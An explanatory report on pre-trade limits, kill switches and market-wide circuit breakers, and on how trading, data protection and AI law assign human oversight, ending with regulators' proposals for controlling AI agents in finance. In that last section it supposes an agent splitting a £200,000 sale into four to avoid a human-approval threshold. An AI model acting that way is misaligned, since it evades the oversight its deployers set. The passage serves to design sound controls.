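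The comparison also favours the limit because a linked $2 million limit might have stopped the firm trading on busy days when nothing was wrong, since the account also held ordinary trades that Knight's systems hadn't yet matched to an order. Knight might well have had to raise the limit, but even at $100 million it would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, at a cost of some $7 million.

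Capital limits also fail when they leave out unfilled orders. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they didn't include orders that were still waiting to be filled. A firm that holds $1.5 million of shares and has another $3 million of buy orders waiting may be about to pass a $2 million limit, even though its current position is below it. The European rules require firms to count every order as soon as they send it.

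According to the SEC, one of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, so the firm knew how to link a limit to trading.

### Kill switches and the cost of stopping

The European Commission's rules require a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets staff stop one faulty program and leave the others running.

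A kill switch usually depends on someone deciding to use it, and that person must be warned quickly. The rules require monitoring systems to produce an alert within five seconds. At its average rate, Knight would have built up $12 million of positions in that time, before anyone could read the alert.

The switch can't undo trades, and using it can leave the firm exposed. Suppose a market maker has bought £10 million of shares, and its software is selling index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If someone uses the switch when the software has sold half the futures, £5 million of the shares are left unprotected. A 2% fall then costs the firm £100,000, which may be more than the original fault would have cost. The rules therefore require firms to plan how they will manage leftover orders and positions, and to test their emergency plans every year.

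Other investors lose when a market maker withdraws, because they have fewer offers to trade with and the spread widens. One firm's absence rarely matters much in a busy market, but if many firms have set similar limits, they may all stop trading at once, as in May 2010.

### Choosing the number

A tight limit stops good orders, which costs the firm money every day and gives traders a reason to ask for a looser one. The firm loses nothing from a loose limit until bad orders get through that a tighter one would have stopped.

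Citigroup's hard block on value stopped an order for one company's shares only if it exceeded $2 billion. The trader meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares in 349 companies, an average of about $166,000 per company. The limit was about 12,000 times that average. The FCA judged the limit too high to be effective, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident.

The lower limit wouldn't have been enough by itself. Citigroup's hard blocks let through 291 orders worth $196 billion. If each had been capped at $250 million, orders worth up to $73 billion could still have gone ahead, more than 1,000 times the intended sale.

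The FCA found that two other hard blocks would each have stopped the entire basket. One was a cap on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a cap since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to the London desk. By 2022 the cap was $4 billion. The other was a block on any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. Citigroup applied this block to orders that went straight to the market, but not to those that went through its algorithms. Because this kind of limit depends on each share's trading volume, it can be tight for a small company's shares without obstructing trade in a large company's.

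In August 2025 the FCA reported that all ten trading firms in its review had adequate pre-trade controls. In most cases the firms had adjusted their limits to the type of algorithm and the asset. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. But some firms hadn't recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of them.

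This result is reassuring, but the review was not a strong test. The FCA started from the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, then requested data and held meetings. Knight's staff had also assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded they satisfied the American rules.

The 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators to review firms in 2024. ESMA was less satisfied with these firms. Most had pre-trade controls, but they set and managed them in different ways that weren't always robust. ESMA responded with its February 2026 briefing, which is a non-binding interpretation of binding rules.

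The briefing treats hard blocks as compulsory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. Traders shouldn't be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces, and nobody should change its threshold without involving risk and compliance staff. The underlying rules allow a firm to send a specific blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but the risk team must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This gives people time to think about an unusual order without slowing down the rest.

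A soft block should trigger at a lower threshold and alert the monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA recommends that dismissing one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Retyping the order would have given the trader a second chance to put 58 million in the right box, though the trader might have repeated the mistake.

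ESMA also expects firms to base their limits on data, test them again after a major change in the market, and record how often each one triggers. A limit that triggers fifty times a day is probably too tight, while one that has never triggered may be too loose or broken. ESMA warns in the briefing that many small adjustments to a machine-learning model can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

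ESMA also considers it good practice to adjust limits during the day as conditions change. That would deal with settings like the one Citigroup loosened in the 2020 panic and then forgot. But if a limit widens whenever prices move quickly, a firm whose own mistake is moving prices will loosen its limit just when it needs it. ESMA suggests that firms measure the effect of their own orders when adjusting limits, which should reduce this risk.

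### Price bands and 24 August 2015

An exchange's limits apply to everyone's orders together, so a fall that no single firm caused can trigger them. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual shares. In 2012 it approved "Limit Up-Limit Down", which prevents trades outside a price band around a share's recent average price. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, exchanges pause it for five minutes.

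A price band that suits a busy market can be too tight for a quiet one. On 14 September 2026 the Korea Exchange began evening trading in about 2,700 shares. Two-minute pauses in individual shares were triggered 1,637 times in four hours, compared with 400 in that day's regular session, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*. Prices were less volatile overall than during the day, but there were so few orders that even a small one could trigger a pause.

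American price bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy made share prices fall sharply at the opening. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* says these products accounted for more than 80% of the halts. Even if only 80% of the 1,278 halts were in these products, each affected product paused about three times on average, so one pause often wasn't enough to settle the price.

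Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses in funds resulted from a surge in trading and a shortage of people and programs willing to take the other side. Halts in one place may have added to the shortage elsewhere. A market maker prices a fund from the shares the fund holds. If some of those shares aren't trading, she can't value the fund accurately or protect herself by trading them, so she is likely to quote less or stop. According to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016), differences in when and how exchanges responded made matters worse. The exchanges later worked to align their procedures.

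The bands also did not always pause trading when prices fell sharply. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of an SEC staff study, reports that shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below their previous close soon after opening, but only one of the six triggered a pause. The bands follow a share's recent price, so a share that opens far below its previous close starts the day with a band around the lower price.

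The market-wide halt, which stops American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, didn't trigger. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, but the published index fell only 5.2% because it used the previous Friday's closing price for any share that hadn't yet opened on its main exchange. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange, where people help to set opening prices on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies.

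It isn't clear that a halt would have helped. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, but a halt triggered after 9:30 would have kept buyers out until at least 9:45.

### When the whole market stops

The main argument for a market-wide halt is that it gives people time. *Critical Market Crashes*, a 2003 work on the causes of crashes, explains that brokers can use the halt to contact clients and get new instructions or more money. The work also gives the main objection, that a halt can increase risk because people trade in anticipation of it.

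Suppose a fund manager must sell some shares today and expects their price to rise by 0.5% in the next 20 minutes. She would normally wait. But the index is already down 7%, trading will halt if it falls 8%, and she expects to get 3% less if she has to sell after a halt. If q is the probability of a halt, waiting pays only when:

- (1 − q) × 0.5 > q × 3
- or, rearranged, q is below about 14%

Above that, she should sell now. Her sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which makes a halt more likely and gives other investors a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

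The evidence for the magnet effect is disputed. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites research that found a magnet effect on the Tehran stock exchange, especially among institutional investors, but its title refers to the opposite effect in China. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that some countries with strict trading limits, such as France, Switzerland and Israel, had some of the largest losses around the 1987 crash. This is only weak evidence that the limits did harm, since countries with unstable markets have more reason to adopt them.

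South Korea had many market-wide halts in 2026. The exchange stops trading for 20 minutes if the KOSPI, the country's main share index, stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute. According to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), traders can cancel orders during a halt but can't send new ones, and an auction then restarts trading. Further thresholds apply at 15% and 20%, and the 20% threshold closes the market for the day.

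On 6 November the KOSPI halt triggered at 9:03 am, minutes after trading began. American technology shares had slumped because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The newspaper counted it as the tenth halt of the year, although some outlets counted it as the eleventh. The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026) implies that only six halts had occurred before 2026.

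The table compares four of the year's halts. The July figure comes from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*, and the November close comes from International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

| Date in 2026 | Fall that triggered the halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 8% | 5.8% |
| 28 July | 8% | 10.8% |
| 15 October | 8% | 7.6% |
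| 6 November | 8% | 6.0% |

On three of the four days, the index finished above the level at which trading had stopped. The halts may have calmed the market, but nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them, and an index that has just fallen 8% may recover a little anyway. On 6 November the South Korean government also held an emergency meeting, and the index recovered part of its losses before the close.

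The halts didn't stop the longer decline. The KOSPI lost 48% between its peak on 22 June and the morning of 23 November, according to International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). The reported causes were economic, mainly doubts about spending on AI and the value of South Korea's two big chipmakers. A twenty-minute halt gives investors enough time to discover that a price is a mistake, as some prices were in May 2010. If they check and still think the shares are worth less, they will sell when trading resumes.

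Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which stops only some of the software. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall 5% and stay down for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes. Program trading uses computers to trade many shares together. Ordinary orders continue. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the sidecar had triggered 43 times on the KOSPI by 30 July, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. After it triggered, share prices often kept falling until the full halt. The sidecar triggered again on 20 and 23 November.

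If program trading had been the main cause of these falls, suspending it should have slowed them more, although five minutes may be too short to have much effect. Korea JoongAng Daily argues that the pause could increase volatility, because orders pile up and reach the market together when it ends. The United States introduced a similar measure after the 1987 crash and abolished it in 1999 because it had done little to slow market declines.

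## What the law requires of human overseers

Trading law holds firms, and sometimes named people inside them, responsible for the limits on their software, but it doesn't require a person to approve each order. Advertising law rarely makes a particular person responsible. It gives some people the right to have a person look at a decision after software has made it, though advertisers are more likely to have that right than viewers.

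### Who answers for a trading algorithm

In the United States, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to an exchange to keep their automatic limits under their own control and review them regularly. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the limits comply with the rule. The certificate covers how the firm designed and reviewed its limits and is not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

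The SEC found Knight Capital's 2012 certificate defective because it didn't certify that the firm's controls complied. A properly worded certificate might not have helped, because Knight's staff had already wrongly concluded that the controls were adequate, and a chief executive who can't inspect a router's code has to rely on their judgement. The SEC brought its case against the firm alone, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

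Britain goes further in holding named individuals responsible. Under its senior managers regime, regulators approve the people who run a financial firm, and each of these managers has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her only if it shows that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Firms must also certify every year that the staff who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job.

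The regime covers technology that a firm gets from outside suppliers. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration. The migration went badly wrong and left customers unable to use their accounts. The FCA intends to treat AI agents in the same way. Its data chief, Jessica Rusu, said it would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

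However, regulators don't always punish an individual. The FCA and PRA fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total over its mistaken order of May 2022, and in their notices they penalised only the firm.

The European rules on algorithmic trading make a firm fully responsible for meeting its obligations even if it bought the software. The London pension fund's broker can't excuse a runaway order by blaming the supplier, and it must have enough knowledge and documentation to run the program properly. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how it works and direct contact with someone who can use the kill switch.

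### What a viewer can ask of an ad platform

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions that software makes alone. Two conditions must both hold:

- The decision is based solely on automated processing.
- It has a legal effect on the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

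The Dublin shoe ad meets the first condition because no person chose to show it to that man, but it almost certainly doesn't meet the second. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities gave the similar example of a fashion retailer that advertises to women aged 25 to 35 around Brussels. They thought some advertising could be significant enough, such as repeated ads for expensive loans aimed at someone already in financial difficulty.

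Job ads are harder to classify. Missing one ad for a mechanic's job may not affect a woman much, but missing hundreds could affect her whole career. The right applies to decisions about an individual, but the skew in who sees the ads appears only in the totals. She also can't contest a decision she doesn't know about.

The GDPR has a simpler right that requires no human reviewer. Anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. In a British case, Meta argued that its ads weren't direct marketing because it aimed them at groups rather than individuals. Meta settled in 2025 by agreeing to stop targeting ads at the woman who had sued, so the court never ruled on the argument.

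The Digital Services Act regulates ad delivery more directly. Platforms must label ads, name who paid for them and explain the main reasons a viewer is seeing them. They can't target ads by profiling people on sensitive data, such as religion or health, or by profiling users they know to be children. The largest platforms' risk assessments must also cover their systems for selecting ads. None of these rules requires a person to be involved each time an ad is shown.

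The Act does require people to be involved in appeals. If Meta rejects the shoe shop's ad or suspends its account for breaking the rules, the shop can complain, and Meta must have qualified staff supervise the decision on that complaint rather than leave it to software alone. The man who saw the ad and the woman who never saw a job ad have no equivalent right to challenge how the platform chose who would see those ads.

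The Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent compliance officer who reports directly to the board. This resembles the trading rules, but the Act's penalties fall on the company, and it has no equivalent of the British power to fine a senior manager.

American law has no general requirement for human oversight of ad delivery. The main limits come from laws against deception and against discrimination in areas such as housing, jobs and credit, which is why Meta's correction system began with a housing case. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeal court allowed a woman to sue over insurance ads that she said Facebook had withheld from her because of her age and sex. The court rejected Facebook's defence under the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content.

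Delivery skew is usually unintentional, so a complainant often has to argue indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. People and states can still sue under laws that recognise disparate impact, but they have fewer means of investigating a platform than federal agencies do.

### Why the AI Act leaves most of this out

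The EU's AI Act has the most detailed human oversight duty of these laws. The maker of a "high-risk" system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Citigroup's covering desk, which took over just before the mistaken order, might not have met that standard.

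But trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as deciding who gets a loan, a school place or a welfare benefit. A trading error mainly puts money at risk, and financial law already regulates trading software closely. Most ad delivery isn't on the list either, presumably because showing someone an ad usually does little harm to their rights.

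Job ads are an exception because the list includes AI systems intended for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". It is less clear whether this covers a platform's general delivery software. Meta could argue that it built the software for all kinds of ads, and a regulator could answer that it places job ads every day.

That argument will have to wait until the high-risk duties apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Until then, a woman in the Netherlands who suspects that she is missing job ads has to rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

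### When a required human makes things worse

Legislators often respond to a worrying algorithm by adding a person to oversee it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators wrongly assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The combination may instead create new weaknesses. For example, a supervisor may stop checking the software because it is usually right.

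A badly designed rule can leave people with less protection than before. The GDPR's right to contest a decision covers only decisions that software makes alone, so a lender could try to deprive borrowers of it by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal without reading the file. European guidance says that such token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, but the borrower can't easily find out whether the reviewer has them.

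Crootof and colleagues don't argue for or against handing decisions to software. Their advice is to decide what the person is for, then regulate the person and the machine as one system, as regulators already do with railways and nuclear reactors. They identify nine kinds of role, including these five:

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and unusual cases | The desk that monitored Citigroup's orders |
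| Resilience | Take over or stop safely when software fails | Staff who traded by hand during the 2010 flash crash |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A reviewer who explains why an ad broke the rules |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | The chief executive who signs the yearly certificate |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader who must retype an order to dismiss a warning |

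A person who suits one oversight role may be useless in another. The chief executive can take responsibility for a trading system but can't catch a bad order. The monitoring desk can, but only if it has time and a usable screen. If a law requires only "human oversight", a firm can point to either one to comply.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews more than forty such policies and finds that they generally expect people to do things that experiments suggest they can't do reliably. He argues that the policies also make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because an official can answer any objection by saying that a person has the final say. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who had little control over it.

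Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it publicly and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. His cases come from government, where an official may have several minutes for each file. The problem is worse in trading, where a supervisor may have no time to review individual decisions.

### Blaming the people who set the limits

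The best argument for accountability is that it gives a firm a reason to build better limits beforehand, and doesn't depend on anyone catching the error in time.

Suppose a cap on large orders would cost a bank £600,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a serious mistake from 2% to 1%. If a mistake costs the bank £40 million, the cap saves it an average of £400,000 a year, which is less than the cap costs. If the bank would also face a £60 million fine, the cap saves an average of £1 million a year and the bank should build it. These amounts are close to those in the case of Citigroup, which lost $48 million on its trades before it paid the fines. A fine is also a rough way to make the bank account for other investors' losses, which its own calculation would leave out.

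Personal penalties may add to this, because shareholders pay a firm's fine, while the manager who refused to fund the cap may have moved to another job. But personal penalties could also encourage managers to collect paperwork showing that they acted reasonably, whether or not it makes trading safer. Knight's compliance staff produced something similar when they listed the controls the firm already had.

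This defence works only for people with power over the system. A senior manager can order a cap, hire staff or delay a launch, but someone covering an extra monitoring desk for the morning cannot, and punishing him would give the firm little reason to change anything. Green's objection is strongest against rules that rely on the person at the desk, and weaker against the trading rules, which mostly put responsibility higher up.

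A law can also put pressure on a company without requiring a human overseer. Taiwan did this with fines for unverified scam ads, and Meta started to verify its advertisers there.

### What regulators propose for AI agents

General-purpose AI agents make human approval harder to rely on. In February 2026, firms told the Bank of England that their usual controls were under strain as agents moved into core work, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by May, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, were suggesting that overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop.

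The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, addressed this point on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". She thought that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. In April, she had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

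Her speech also raised the idea of a market-wide control, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* treated the speech as a possible change of policy, since the Bank had for years called existing rules sufficient. Breeden was more tentative about the market-wide control, listing it among the questions that the Bank's simulations of trading agents could explore, along with whether markets are resilient enough without one.

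A switch that stopped only AI agents would require identifying their orders first, and it might remove buyers along with sellers. South Korea's "sidecar" rule already suspends one kind of automated trading, and prices there have often kept falling afterwards. A switch that stopped everyone would not require identifying AI orders, but it would be much like today's market-wide halt.

Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests another approach, which is to let authorities withdraw AI agents' access to financial systems. Authorities could, for example, register the electronic wallets that agents control and prepare powers to cut agents off in dangerous situations. They could relax the controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. Human overseers would not have to judge each transaction, but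 they would still have to decide when to cut off access, possibly within seconds.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, calls for human approval of selected actions. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A pension fund might let an agent sell up to £50,000 of shares without approval. If the agent made 500 sales a day and 2% exceeded that limit, a manager would have only ten to review. The fund would also have to count related sales together, or the agent could avoid approval by splitting a £200,000 sale into four.

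The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped that line. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final version warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways, and that their abilities can change when they get new tools or instructions. A manager may therefore be responsible for an agent that has changed considerably since they approved it. The June draft makes clear that the FSB's decisions aren't binding, so each country has to decide whether to enforce the advice.

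British regulators have mostly kept to existing law since Breeden's speech. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). The FCA told Parliament on 13 October that it wasn't asking for new powers over AI yet (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). It does plan to make firms report serious AI failures and near misses under its existing incident rules. In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also stopped short of calling for new regulations. He stressed that people have long delegated decisions and faced the risk that an agent's goals will differ from their own.

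On 30 October, the FCA and three other British regulators stated that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Under the competition authority's guidance on customer-facing agents, which that regulator, one of the four, updated the same day, a business that uses another company's agent is still responsible for what the agent does. If the Dublin shop sold to British customers through a bought-in agent that misled them about a discount, it couldn't pass the blame to the supplier. The European rule on bought trading algorithms applies the same principle.

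Firms still give AI agents limited freedom. Of the 105 firms that answered the British regulators' full survey, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that recent incidents show how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

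The committee also identified unsettled questions about liability and compensation. Suppose a saver asks an agent to move some money into cash, and the agent sells all her shares just before the price rises. The agent's supplier might blame her instruction, while her broker might say it only carried out a valid order. According to Business Quarter, to decide who should compensate her, firms will have to establish which system started the transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.
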